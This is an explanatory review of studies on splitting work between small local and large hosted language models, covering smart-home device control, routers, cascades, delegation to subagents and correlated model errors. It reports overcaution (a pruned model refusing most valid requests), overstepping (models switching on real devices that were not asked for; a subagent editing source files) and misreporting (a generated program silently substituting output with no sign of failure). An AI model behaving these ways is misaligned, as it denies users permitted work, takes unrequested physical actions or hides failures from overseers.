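The first three sites used the deployed prompts unchanged. Those for planning and code generation run to several hundred lines, so the researchers wrote shorter versions, although the abstract describes all the prompts as unmodified. The researchers also wrote the answer key. After looking at outputs, they changed three routing answers and part of the planning prompt. Those changes helped the hosted model and slightly hurt three local ones, so they didn't favour the paper's conclusion. Some of the researchers belong to Waldiez, the group behind Wactorz, and NVIDIA supported the work with a grant.

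### How the models ranked

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Routing | Action | Actuation | Planning | Code | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0 | 71.4 | 33.6 | 8 | 24 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61.1 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 30 | 36 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7 | 92.9 | 50.9 | 52 | 38 | 58.2 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 83.3 | 89.3 | 56.0 | 46 | 34 | 57.1 |
| Gemma4 E4B | 91.7 | 96.4 | 81.9 | 50 | 80 | 78.6 |
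| Gemma4 12B | 86.1 | 89.3 | 95.7 | 76 | 84 | 88.2 |
| Gemma4 26B | 91.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 | 88 | 80 | 90.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.6 | 92.9 | 93.1 | 82 | 94 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 99.1 | 84 | 100 | 95.4 |

The ranking changes from site to site. Qwen3.5 4B ties for the best local score at routing and comes second to last at actuation. Haiku is near the top at code generation but scores below five of the local models at routing. A single overall score would be a poor guide to choosing a model for a given site.

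Larger models didn't score higher on every kind of call either. Qwen3.5 4B scored 50.9% at actuation, while the 2B model in the same family scored 62.1%, even though the 4B model was well ahead at routing and planning. Gemma4 E4B matched the 26B model at code generation but was 38 points behind it at planning.

Kasnesis and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare the best local model, Gemma4 26B, with the hosted ones, and found a significant difference only in code generation. Gemma4 26B failed ten code cases that Sonnet passed, and passed none that Sonnet failed (*p* = 0.002). It failed eight that Haiku passed, and passed one that Haiku failed (*p* = 0.039). The result against Haiku depends on the choice of local model, because Gemma4 12B was slightly better at code. It failed eight cases that Haiku passed, but passed three that Haiku failed, and this difference was not significant (*p*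 ≈ 0.23).

The lack of a significant difference at the other four sites is only weak evidence that the models perform equally well there. At actuation, Sonnet made one mistake and Gemma4 26B made six. The *p*-value for that difference can't be below 0.06, but the difference in error rate is still large for a system that unlocks doors. Each model also answered each case only once. The researchers turned randomness off, but they say that plans and code still vary between runs, and they don't report how much.

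### Acting and refusing

Actuation is the only kind of call where a wrong answer immediately moves something in the building. Of the 116 actuation requests, 77 could be carried out and 39 asked for a device the building didn't have. Seven requests went to both buildings although only one had the device, so the correct answer was a call for one building and an empty list for the other.

Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list for every request, so it never turned on a light. It still scored 33.6% because an empty list was the right answer to all 39 impossible requests. Three other small models scored higher, but none of them would be fit to use.

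| Model | Correct on 77 possible requests | Refused, of 39 impossible requests | Accuracy on all 116 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 39 | 33.6% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59 | 13 | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20 | 39 | 50.9% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 60 | 5 | 56.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69 | 39 | 93.1% |

Gemma4 E2B acted on 34 of the 39 impossible requests (87.2%), an error called over-actuation, in which a model acts when it should do nothing. Qwen3.5 4B often did nothing when it should have acted. It returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible requests, although it was right on 20 of the 21 it answered. This is why it scored lower than the smaller Qwen3.5 model, which answered far more often.

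Kasnesis and colleagues argue that a developer has to look at both rates together. One simple way is to multiply them, which gives 0 for the always-empty model, 0.10 for Gemma4 E2B, 0.26 for both the 2- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, and 0.90 for Haiku. Despite their equal scores, one Qwen model would be useless in a home most of the time, while the other might switch off the wrong appliance.

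The prompt had warned the models about this, with an example in which the user asks to turn off a TV that isn't there and the correct answer is an empty list, and with the sentence "Acting on the wrong device is far worse than doing nothing." In one building, Qwen3.5 2B still acted on all twelve requests for absent devices outside the shared set, while in the other it refused nine of twelve. Testing only in the second building would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

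Larger tests have found both faults. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on thousands of artificial requests. Qwen2.5-7B rejected none of the 6,765 test commands that named a missing device or function. With four worked examples in the prompt, it rejected 14%, and the same examples raised GPT-4o's rejection rate from 79% to 87%. Larger models can also detect the problem and act anyway. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a request to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that didn't exist. GPT-4.1 responded by running the living room heat pump.

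The best evidence on over-refusal comes from *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026), by Zhang, Lange and colleagues in Amazon's Alexa group. They removed parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, then retrained it on smart-home requests. With half of the model gone, one version refused 99.9% of HomeBench's infeasible requests, but it also refused 80.8% of the valid ones, up from 7.7% before the cut. One explanation the researchers offer is that a valid call needs the right device, operation and value, while a refusal is the same easy output every time.

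Training can move a model along this trade-off. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on 204 successful runs by GPT-5.1. On explicit commands, its success rate rose from 8% to 30% on infeasible requests and fell from 28% to 24% on feasible ones. There were 50 requests of each kind, so the fall amounts to two requests and could be chance. A 32-billion-parameter model improved on both kinds. Developers who train a model to refuse should still check that it hasn't started to refuse feasible requests.

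### Why valid output doesn't prevent wrong actions

A natural safeguard is to constrain the output to fit the schema. For actuation, a developer could add the building's device list to the schema, so the model could write only the identifiers of real devices.

Checking that the device's identifier was on the list would have stopped few of the mistakes. The nine models gave 70 wrong responses to impossible requests, at least 60 of them from Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 2B. In 76% of the wrong calls, the device was real but wasn't the one the user had asked for. If someone asks for the TV and the model switches off a lamp, the call passes the check because the lamp's identifier is on the list. To block it, the software would have to work out which device the user meant, which is the model's job.

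The restriction might do harm in some of the remaining cases. A call to an invented device fails without moving anything. If the restriction blocks the invented name, the model can only return an empty list or call a real device, and a model that tends to make calls may call the real device and move it.

Experiments on tool calling in general support the same conclusion. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested three models on single calls from BFCL, with and without a schema constraint.

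| Model | Valid format, without and with constraint | Correct calls, without and with constraint | Correct abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% → 100% | 52.0% → 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% → 100% | 55.5% → 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% → 100% | 54.5% → 54.5% | 46.0% |

The constraint raised accuracy only for the model that had been making format errors, and that model's accuracy rose about a third as much as its validity. Verma suggests that the constraint mostly repaired calls that were already right in substance. Llama and Mistral were one point apart on correct calls, but Mistral called a function in more than half of the cases that required no call. In another of Verma's experiments, constrained output lowered Llama's accuracy by 25 points and Qwen's by about one, so a developer should measure the effect on each model.

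In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, Chavan (2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Constraining their output to a schema made it 100% valid for all five models. Some errors disappeared, such as prices written as text instead of numbers. But when a request needed a web search and then an email, the smallest model only ever made the search call, which was still valid because the schema required at least one call. Another model made both calls but filled the body of the email with "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." Fourteen tasks are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, but these two cases show that valid output can still fail the task.

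### What the calls cost

Running all 280 cases on Sonnet cost $12.13, and actuation accounted for 81% of that. Actuation prompts averaged 28,122 tokens because they contained the building's whole device list, while code-generation prompts averaged 814. Code generation, the only kind of call where local models were clearly behind, accounted for 3.5% of the cost. Moving actuation to a local model therefore removes most of the cost while leaving the hard calls to the large model.

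Kasnesis and colleagues calculated how accurate the system would be if each site used the local model that had scored best there. This combination gets 91.8% of the 280 cases right, compared with 95.4% for Sonnet at every site. Gemma4 26B alone gets 90.7%, so the combination gets only three more cases right. The researchers chose the best model for each site using the same cases they then scored, which makes the combination look a little better than it would on new requests.

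The paper describes the local assignment as having no per-call cost, which leaves out the machine and its electricity. A cheaper hosted model also narrows the cost gap. All 280 cases cost $3.06 on Haiku 4.5, a quarter of the Sonnet bill, and Anthropic lists its successor, Haiku 5.5, at a tenth of the price per token for prompts of this length.

Putting the user's request after the device list might also have reduced the bill for hosted models. The actuation prompt puts the request before the list, and prompt caching reuses only the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so each new request stops the provider from reusing the list. The recorded cost for Haiku matches its full input price, so caching seems to have saved nothing. However, a household that gives a command every few hours would rarely benefit from a cache that lasts five minutes.

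Local models were slower than hosted ones at actuation, where people notice a delay most. Gemma4 26B took an average of 10.1 seconds per request and the 12B model took 14.0, compared with 2.5 for Haiku and 3.2 for Sonnet. Local models were faster at the two labelling sites, which had short prompts. They took half a second or less, while the hosted models took 0.9 to 2.5 seconds. The researchers didn't vary the length of the device list, so it is unclear how much slower or less accurate the local models would become in a larger building.

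### Can a developer choose each model separately?

In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) give two conditions under which choosing models one site at a time finds the best combination. A model that is better at one site must stay better there whatever models the other sites use, and improving one site must not make another worse. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions don't always hold, but their method still beat using any single model throughout by 5% to 70% on the systems they tested.

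*AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) tested a question-answering system made of two models, a planner that can delegate work and a solver that has search tools. The system got 31.71% of the questions right with Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, and 74.27% with Ministral 3 8B as the planner and Opus as the solver. Opus was the worst planner tested because it often answered from memory instead of delegating, so the solver's search tools went unused. Ministral, though a weaker model, passed the work to the solver.

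Nine models at five sites give 59,049 possible combinations, far too many to try. Wactorz needs fewer tests because most requests pass through only some of the sites. According to Wactorz's *Technical Reference & Developer Guide*, a router first sends each message to one of four handlers, and only standing rules go to the planner. Planning and code generation are probably the two sites whose model choices depend most on each other, since the code has to carry out the plan. A developer could test those two as a pair and the rest separately, then try the chosen combination on the running system.

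### The live test

Kasnesis and colleagues tested the whole system in one of the two buildings, using 43 requests and three assignments of models. A person at the site judged whether the requested effect happened, with no other changes and nothing untrue in the reply.

| Assignment | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| All five sites hosted | 39 of 43 |
| Planning and code generation hosted, the rest local | 39 of 43 |
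| All five sites local | 35 of 43 |

The mixed assignment cost 28% as much as the fully hosted one. Based on the benchmark, the hosted model was expected to do better on device-control requests, and its advantage was one case out of 26.

This is encouraging for the mixed assignment, but 43 requests are too few to establish that it is as good. A score of 39 out of 43 is compatible with a true success rate between about 78% and 96%. The drop to 35 isn't conclusive either, since a difference of four requests gives a *p*-value of at least 0.125. The one judge also knew which assignment was running, which matters more for judging whether a reply was accurate than whether a lamp came on. One request succeeded under two assignments and failed under the third, which the researchers attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

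The fully hosted system still failed four requests, although Sonnet had passed every code-generation case in the benchmark. Some failures came from the surrounding software and could appear only when the programs ran. One request failed because of a function in the framework. In another, the new program couldn't connect to a language model, so it produced a statistical summary instead and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

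The running system also has protections that the benchmark leaves out. According to the Wactorz guide, it checks before planning that the building has the kinds of device a rule needs. That could matter even for the strongest model. In the benchmark, Sonnet declined only one of the five rules that the building couldn't support, while Gemma4 E4B declined all five. (The paper's text reverses this, saying that Sonnet wrongly planned in 20% of cases.) Five cases are too few to rank the models, but they show that a large model can also plan rules it should decline. Wactorz also removes a common coding mistake automatically and asks the model to repair programs that crash at start-up, according to the guide, so some faulty code would work in practice.

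Several live requests never reached code generation because Wactorz keeps a catalogue of ready-made programs and starts one when a request matches it. Code generation makes up 18% of the benchmark, but in daily use its share may be much smaller, and the share of simple device commands much larger. The paper doesn't report how often a real household makes each kind of call. A developer with another system would need to count how often it makes each kind of call, as well as test them, because the prompts, catalogue and device lists in this study all come from one framework.

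## What is lost when a large model hands its legwork to a small one?

Gu and Lin (2026) found in *Delegent* that a large model can hand most of its searching and testing to a small one and still solve about as many coding and search tasks, often at less than half the cost. The tasks took longer, and the samples were too small to rule out a modest loss in coding performance. Under the same instructions, the large model's own subagents solved four or five more coding tasks out of 50 than the small models did.

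### Cascades, routers and delegation

Developers combine cheap and expensive models in three main ways:

- In a cascade, the small model attempts the task, something checks its answer, and the large model redoes the task if the answer fails the check.
- A router picks one model for each request before any model has attempted it.
- In delegation, the large model leads the task, gives subtasks to small models, and writes the final answer itself.

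FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2024) is an early cascade, and RouteLLM (Ong and colleagues, 2025) is an early router. Assigning a fixed model to each call site, as in the home-automation study, is also a form of routing.

A cascade loses quality when its check accepts a wrong answer, and a router does when it sends a hard request to a weak model. Delegation loses quality when the lead model relies on a report that is wrong or incomplete.

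### When does a cascade save money?

Let *S* be the cost of the small model's attempt, *V* the cost of checking it, *L* the cost of the large model doing the task, and *r* the share of tasks that the large model has to redo. The cascade saves money if

*S* + *V* + *rL* < *L*

or equivalently if *S* + *V* < (1 − *r*)*L*. Even if the small model and the check cost nothing, the saving can't exceed 1 − *r*, the share of tasks that the large model never sees.

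Gu and Lin report that their large model, GPT-6.1-Sol, cost $2.11 per task on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, and that a 27-billion-parameter model working alone solved 5 of 30 tasks. With a perfect check, the large model would redo the other 25, so *r* is 83% and the attempt and check together must cost less than $0.35 for the cascade to save money. Suppose they cost $0.25. The average cost is then $0.25 + 0.83 × $2.11, or $2.01, a saving of only 5%. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the tasks the small model can solve are likely to be ones the large model finishes cheaply. A 2-billion-parameter model solved none of the 30 tasks, so putting it first in a cascade would only raise the cost.

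A check that misses wrong answers makes a cascade cheaper but less accurate. If the check also accepted 5 of the 25 wrong answers, the large model would redo only 20 tasks and the saving would rise to 21%, but the cascade would return five wrong answers. Small models are often bad at judging their own work, as the command-line tests showed, so a cascade works best where a program can check the answer cheaply, for example by running existing tests.

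### Can a router tell which requests are hard?

With a router, a developer never pays to run the same task twice, but the router has to estimate difficulty from the request alone. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) tested four open-source routers on 100 customer-service sessions from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The best router succeeded in 81.3% of sessions, but it chose the mid-sized model 97% of the time, and that model scored 81.0% without a router. RouteLLM scored 54.3%, the same as the small model. A third router divided requests among small, mid-sized and strong models and scored 73.0%. Always using the mid-sized model would have succeeded more often than that, though it would have cost more than always using the small one.

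Routing also added little in *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (2026), which used questions from LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark. One method produced one more correct answer than sending every question to Claude Haiku, and another produced two more.

*AdaptRouter* (2026) reports a much better result. Its router kept 96.7% of the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model that reasons before answering, at 12.56% of the cost. Most of that saving seems to come from skipping the reasoning. The router cost three quarters as much as the same model with reasoning turned off, which implies that turning reasoning off would by itself cut the cost to about 17%. The router was slightly less accurate than the model without reasoning. Routing has more to offer when the models are good at different things. With a choice of hosted models, the router scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Sonnet 5.5 used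 alone, at less than half the cost of either.

A developer could also switch to a cheaper model partway through a task, once the planning is done. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *The handoff that saved 3%, not 30%*, tested this at the company Workloft by replaying the records of 20 agent jobs. Using the cheaper model for everything after the switch would have cut costs by 43% to 62%. A cautious version that returned to the expensive model whenever a step looked hard would have saved only 2.5% to 3.6%. Hard steps appeared late in all 20 jobs.

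The replay counted 334 of those steps as hard but didn't test whether the cheap model would have failed them. In 178 of the 334, the only sign of difficulty was that the agent had found a new file. Search subagents are good at finding files, so the rule for counting steps as hard may have been too cautious. The result still suggests that a job doesn't divide neatly into a hard beginning and an easy end. Delegation avoids this problem because the large model can hand out an easy subtask at any point and stay in charge of the rest.

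### How Delegent divides the work

Delegent is a harness built on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which already lets its main model start subagents. Gu and Lin, of the University of Waterloo, added a relay that checks the model named in each call and sends the main model's calls to GPT-6.1-Sol and the subagents' calls to a small model on a local GPU. For the small model, they tested Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits per parameter, which fits on one workstation GPU, and MiniCPM5-2B, which fits on a laptop. Both are general models with no extra training for the job.

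A coding subtask goes through these steps:

1. The large model writes a brief. In one DeepSWE task, which added module-loading options to the interpreter for a language called ABS, it asked which files and functions it would need to change and how to run the relevant tests.
2. The subagent starts with an empty context and works in the same copy of the code, using Claude Code's ordinary tools.
3. It returns a report of at most 150 words, with file paths, line numbers and exact error messages.
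4. The large model reads the report, checks any fact that its fix depends on, and edits the code itself.

The large model never receives the output of the subagent's tools. On an average DeepSWE task, the 27-billion-parameter model ran about 24 code searches, read about 30 files or parts of files, and ran the tests 12 times. Nearly all the files it wrote were throwaway scripts. The 2-billion-parameter model worked similarly but took more steps, and it edited the project's source files in 9 of 50 runs.

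For search, the large model gives the subagent one focused question, such as whether a candidate answer fits a clue. The subagent can search, read documents, condense its own notes and finish. Its report contains an answer, supporting quotations with their sources, and a confidence level. The harness then records whether each quotation appears word for word in the cited document.

This lookup takes little compute, needs no model and catches invented quotations. It can't show that a real quotation answers the question or that the subagent didn't overlook a better document. Coding reports get no automatic check, and the large model has only a warning in its instructions that they can be wrong.

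### What Delegent saved

The table gives the number of coding tasks solved and the large model's average cost per task. All costs include the discount for prompt caching.

| Test | Large model alone | With 27B subagents | With 2B subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 46, $0.24 | 46, $0.11 | 47, $0.13 |
| SWE-bench Pro (75 tasks) | 63, $0.62 | 63, $0.23 | 62, $0.27 |
| DeepSWE (50 tasks) | 29, $2.11 | 29, $0.70 | 30, $0.71 |

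Paying for the 27-billion-parameter model at a commercial rate would add 3 to 10 cents per task. The total would then be 57% of the original cost on SWE-bench Verified, 43% on SWE-bench Pro and 38% on DeepSWE.

Delegation saves more on longer tasks, as one would expect when the large model rereads its whole record at every step. On coding tasks that took the large model fewer than 25 calls alone, delegation cut its cost to about 60% of the original, but 11% of those tasks became more expensive. On tasks that took more than 200 calls, delegation cut the cost to about a quarter.

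On 694 search questions, the large model answered 663 correctly with or without the 27-billion-parameter subagents. Delegation cut its cost per question from 9.1 cents to 3.7, or 41% of the original. The saving was smallest on BrowseComp-Plus, where the cost fell only to 63%. There the large model could search the documents as files and read just the matching lines, so it had less reading to delegate. The other questions used a larger web collection whose search tool returned whole documents, and costs fell to between 25% and 31%.

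The search figures leave out the cost of running the small model. It made an average of 194 calls per question to save 5.4 cents, so the saving disappears if a call costs more than about 0.03 cents. In the coding tests, a call to the same model cost about 0.1 cents at the commercial rate. Search calls were probably cheaper because the model didn't reason before answering, but Gu and Lin have no token counts for them. Delegated search saves money for someone with a spare GPU, but if each call is charged for, it might cost as much as letting the large model do everything.

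Delegation also takes longer. The median DeepSWE task took 38 minutes with the 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 25 minutes without it, and short tasks on SWE-bench Verified took about twice as long. A faster GPU would reduce the delay.

### How much comes from the instructions?

For coding, Delegent gives the large model a short set of instructions to delegate investigation and testing, make all code changes itself, ask for short reports and stop keeping a task list. Gu and Lin tested each kind of subagent on DeepSWE with and without these instructions. Costs are for GPT-6.1-Sol only, as a share of its ordinary cost.

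| Subagents run on | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 29 of 50, 100% | 34 of 50, 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28 of 50, 55% | 29 of 50, 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 22 of 50, 51% | 30 of 50, 34% |

Without the instructions, the team with the 2-billion-parameter model solved seven fewer tasks than the large model did on its own. The team with the 27-billion-parameter model solved only one fewer. Good instructions therefore seem to matter most when the small model is weak, probably because they keep it away from work it can't do.

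Even without a small model, the instructions also cut the cost of GPT-6.1-Sol to 60% of its original level. Replacing its subagents with the 27-billion-parameter model then removed another 27 percentage points, so Gu and Lin credit the instructions with about three fifths of the saving. But the split depends on which change comes first. Adding the small model first cuts the cost by 45 points and the instructions then cut it by another 22, which would credit the instructions with only a third of the saving. Neither figure is the true share, because each change reduces the amount left for the other to save.

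Without Delegent, GPT-6.1-Sol already started subagents on 98% of DeepSWE tasks, and those subagents accounted for 53% of its cost, so Delegent mostly moved existing delegation to a cheaper model. It also cut the large model's own turns from 84 to fewer than 50, partly because the large model had been using 23 calls per task for its task list and messages to subagents.

Claude Opus 5.5 had fewer such calls to save. It plans before it edits and took only 18 turns per task when working alone, so delegation only cut its cost to 69% of what it was alone. It solved 34 of 50 tasks alone and an average of 38 with small subagents. Gu and Lin don't claim that delegation improves results, since another set of runs might not repeat the gain.

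Special training might still make a small subagent more useful. *Terminus-4B*, a Microsoft paper, describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to run terminal commands and report the results. The model cut the main agent's token use by up to about 30% with no reported loss on SWE-bench Pro. That percentage isn't comparable with Delegent's because Delegent's measures cost and comes from a different agent. But Delegent shows that models without special training can do this work, so a developer should try one with clear instructions before paying to train a specialised model.

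### How strong is the evidence of no loss?

Gu and Lin claim that delegation causes no loss in task performance. Equal totals support that claim only as far as the number of tasks allows. If two set-ups solve the same number of *n* tasks but disagree on *d* of them, the 95% interval for the difference between their true success rates is roughly

±1.96 × √*d* / *n*

The paper gives only totals, so *d* is unknown. If the large model alone and the team with the 27-billion-parameter model got different results on a fifth of the coding tasks, the interval for the 50 DeepSWE tasks would be ±12 percentage points. The true success rate could then have fallen from 58% to 46% without the test detecting it. For all 175 coding tasks, of which each set-up solved 138, the interval would be about ±7 points.

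The search result is much stronger. Each set-up got 31 of 694 questions wrong, so they disagreed on at most 62. Even at 62, the interval for the difference in accuracy is only ±2.2 points. The result is a little less certain than that because some questions appear to be in more than one of the sets. The questions were also easy for GPT-6.1-Sol, which answered 96% of them correctly alone. A loss of 2.2 points would add about 15 wrong answers to the 31 it gave alone, an increase of about half.

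The comparison with the large model's default behaviour also hides a possible loss. With the same instructions, subagents running on GPT-6.1-Sol helped solve 34 DeepSWE tasks, against 29 and 30 for the small models. The difference of at most five tasks is not significant under McNemar's test and may be due to chance. But this comparison isolates the change of model, and it suggests a loss of 8 to 10 percentage points.

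Whether such a loss would matter depends on what a solved task is worth. The all-GPT-6.1-Sol team cost about $1.27 per task, which is 60% of the ordinary cost. The team with the 27-billion-parameter model cost $0.81, including the small model's commercial price. Over 50 tasks, the stronger team cost about $23 more and solved five more, or roughly $4.60 for each additional solution. That is probably worth paying for a company that would otherwise pay a programmer to finish the job, but it might not be for someone with a limited budget and many tasks to try.

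The large drop without instructions is also uncertain. The fall from 29 tasks to 22 is statistically significant only if the two set-ups had different outcomes on nine tasks or fewer, which seems unlikely for runs this long and variable. The recovery from 22 to 30 is uncertain for the same reason. Measuring how much the instructions help a 2-billion-parameter model would take several runs per task, or a few hundred tasks.

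### Cheap planners and cheap programmers

A larger experiment gives some idea of which subtasks are safe to delegate. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) tested teams of coding agents on the 200 tasks in ProgramBench. In each task, the agent gets a program it can run but not read, along with its documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. Hidden tests determine the score.

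A lead agent could use other agents, called workers, for planning, for writing code or for checking it. The lead did the remaining work itself. The strong model was GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheap one was GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted model whose size OpenAI doesn't publish. Samway and colleagues measured the efficiency of a team by how much it gained over a single agent for each extra dollar:

η = (*R*<sub>team</sub> − *R*<sub>solo</sub>) / (*C*<sub>team</sub> − *C*<sub>solo</sub>)

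Here *R* is the average score and *C* is the total cost. With a strong lead, strong planners gained 3.8 points per $100 and cheap planners gained 51. Cheap programmers lost 12 points per $100, because the team scored lower than the strong model working alone and cost more. Cheap checkers left the score about the same.

Samway and colleagues found that a team with a strong lead model and cheap planners achieved 47.5% of the improvement of an all-strong team for 13.9% of the extra cost. With 16 cheap planners, the team came within 1.4 points of an all-strong team and cost 70% less, but they ran each of the fixed-size teams only once.

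Cheap workers couldn't make up for a weak lead. With Luna workers throughout, replacing a Luna lead with the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. A Terra lead with Luna workers still scored 10.3% lower than Sol alone.

"Planning" in this experiment was mostly investigation. The workers ran the mystery program with different inputs, recorded what it did and reported back, and the lead designed and wrote the replacement. Delegent's subagents did similar work when they located code and reproduced bugs. Both studies therefore support the conclusion that a cheap model can gather facts for a strong model to act on, but that the strong model should write the code.

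Gu and Lin also cite their 2-billion-parameter model's poor result without instructions as support for this division. This is weaker support than it seems, because the instructions also told the large model to check facts, ask for short reports and wait for its subagents. Any of these could explain the recovery from 22 to 30 solved tasks. Only Samway and colleagues tested code-writing as a separate job.

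The studies seem to disagree about checking mainly because their aims differ. Samway and colleagues added workers to raise the score, and their all-strong teams cost three to seven times as much as a single agent. Cheap checkers didn't help in ProgramBench, so for that aim they were an added expense with no benefit. Delegent delegates checking to small models to replace work that the large model would otherwise do, so a checker that leaves the score unchanged is a success if it costs less.

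The best job for workers also depends on the task. ProgramBench hides how the program works, so the agent has a lot to find out before writing any code. Samway and colleagues also tried Commit0-Lite, in which the agent fills in 16 Python libraries whose file layout and function names are already in place, and workers helped most there by writing code. This is weak evidence, because there were only 16 tasks and most were nearly solved already, but it makes sense that investigation helps less when the plan comes with the task.

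### Adapting the instructions to each model

Delegent gives the large model the same instructions whichever small model it works with. Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, instead adapted the instructions to each model, reasoning that one prompt can make different models fail in different ways. The experiment used a banking benchmark and measured success on held-out test tasks. One of its three budget settings also routed difficult situations to a larger model.

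The 7% includes the cost of running the models but not the developer's time. Suppose a task costs $0.50 on the frontier model and a developer spends $5,000 worth of time on the instructions. The work pays for itself after about 10,750 tasks, and the developer may have to redo the instructions when a new model comes out. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. A benchmark provides one, but a company would have to build its own, as it would for a cascade.

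Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark* describes a smaller case, in which rewriting the instructions improved GPT-5-mini's results by 22%. The model had originally succeeded in 55% of its attempts at 20 telecom customer-service scenarios, with two attempts at each. If the 22% is relative to that rate, that is about five more successes in 40 attempts, which could easily be chance.

A fair test would require the same effort on the large model's instructions, because Delegent's instructions also cut the cost of GPT-6.1-Sol when it ran its own subagents.

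## What can go wrong when routine work is delegated in bulk?

A model that gets 99.5% of its calls right makes 5,000 mistakes in a million calls, and agents reach such numbers quickly. Delegent's small model averaged 194 calls per search question, so at that error rate about one call per question would be wrong. Many of these mistakes do no harm because the lead model detects them or never uses the result. The others end up in records, messages and reports that nobody planned to check.

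At this volume, a small difference in error rate can cancel a large difference in price. Suppose each of the million calls has 1,000 input tokens. The input costs $100 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $2,000 on Claude Sonnet 5.5. If Haiku were wrong 0.5% of the time and Sonnet 0.2% (both rates are invented for illustration), Haiku would save $1,900 but make 3,000 more mistakes. If each mistake cost more than about 63 cents to fix, the extra mistakes would cost more than Haiku saved. A wrong refund usually costs more than that, and an unnecessary file search costs less.

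### When models make the same mistakes

A common way to catch mistakes is to ask several models the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three models each get a yes-or-no question wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

or about 0.7%. Over a million questions, that is 7,250 wrong majorities, compared with 50,000 wrong answers from one model. If the three models always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 5% of the time, and the company has paid for two extra models and gained nothing.

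Real models make some errors in common and others independently. Suppose 3% of the questions mislead all three models, and each model also errs independently on another 2%. The majority answer is then wrong about 3.1% of the time. Adding more models could remove the 0.1 points that come from independent errors, but not the 3 points that come from shared ones.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often language models make the same mistakes. On one, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

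Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, shared a base architecture or were similar in size. Accurate models also did so more often, even when they had none of these things in common. A company that uses a large model to check a small one may therefore miss errors the two share, especially if it trained the small model on the large one's outputs. In a related test, Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

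The 60% figure measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong about the same question, so it can't be used directly in the calculation for three models. Multiple-choice questions also tend to have one tempting wrong option, which would attract people too.

More recent studies have similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weak models could explain part of that gap, but even if 15 models averaged only 70%, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time if their errors were independent.

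*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. If three forecasts have equally large errors with correlation *r*, the typical error of their average is √((1 + 2*r*)/3) times that of a single forecast. Averaging therefore reduces the typical error by 42% when errors are independent, but by only 8% when their correlation is 0.77. Part of the models' correlation would appear even among excellent forecasters, because some events surprise everyone.

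Current models also fail on the same inputs. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 hosted models on tasks that are easy for people, each in four slightly different versions. On one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers on that version and 11 on the other three combined.

Errors that share a cause may need only one fix, even if a misread date format has produced 5,000 of them. Until someone finds the cause, though, the errors keep affecting the same customers or records, and every call site that uses the model may repeat them.

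### Errors that leave no trace

Software can detect some errors. If a search agent invents a quotation, a program can search for it in the cited document, as Delegent does. If a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the call fails and the log records the failure.

A reviewer can't find omissions by checking only what a report contains. Suppose a collection of 100,000 records contains 1,000 that matter to a legal case, and a search agent with 95% recall reports 950 of them. If all 950 are relevant and every quotation is genuine, a reviewer who reads the whole report will find no mistakes, and nothing in it will indicate that 50 records are missing.

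A reviewer could look for relevant records the agent missed by sampling the 99,050 it didn't return. Only about 1 in 2,000 of these is relevant, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 60% chance of containing none. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewer would have to read about 5,900.

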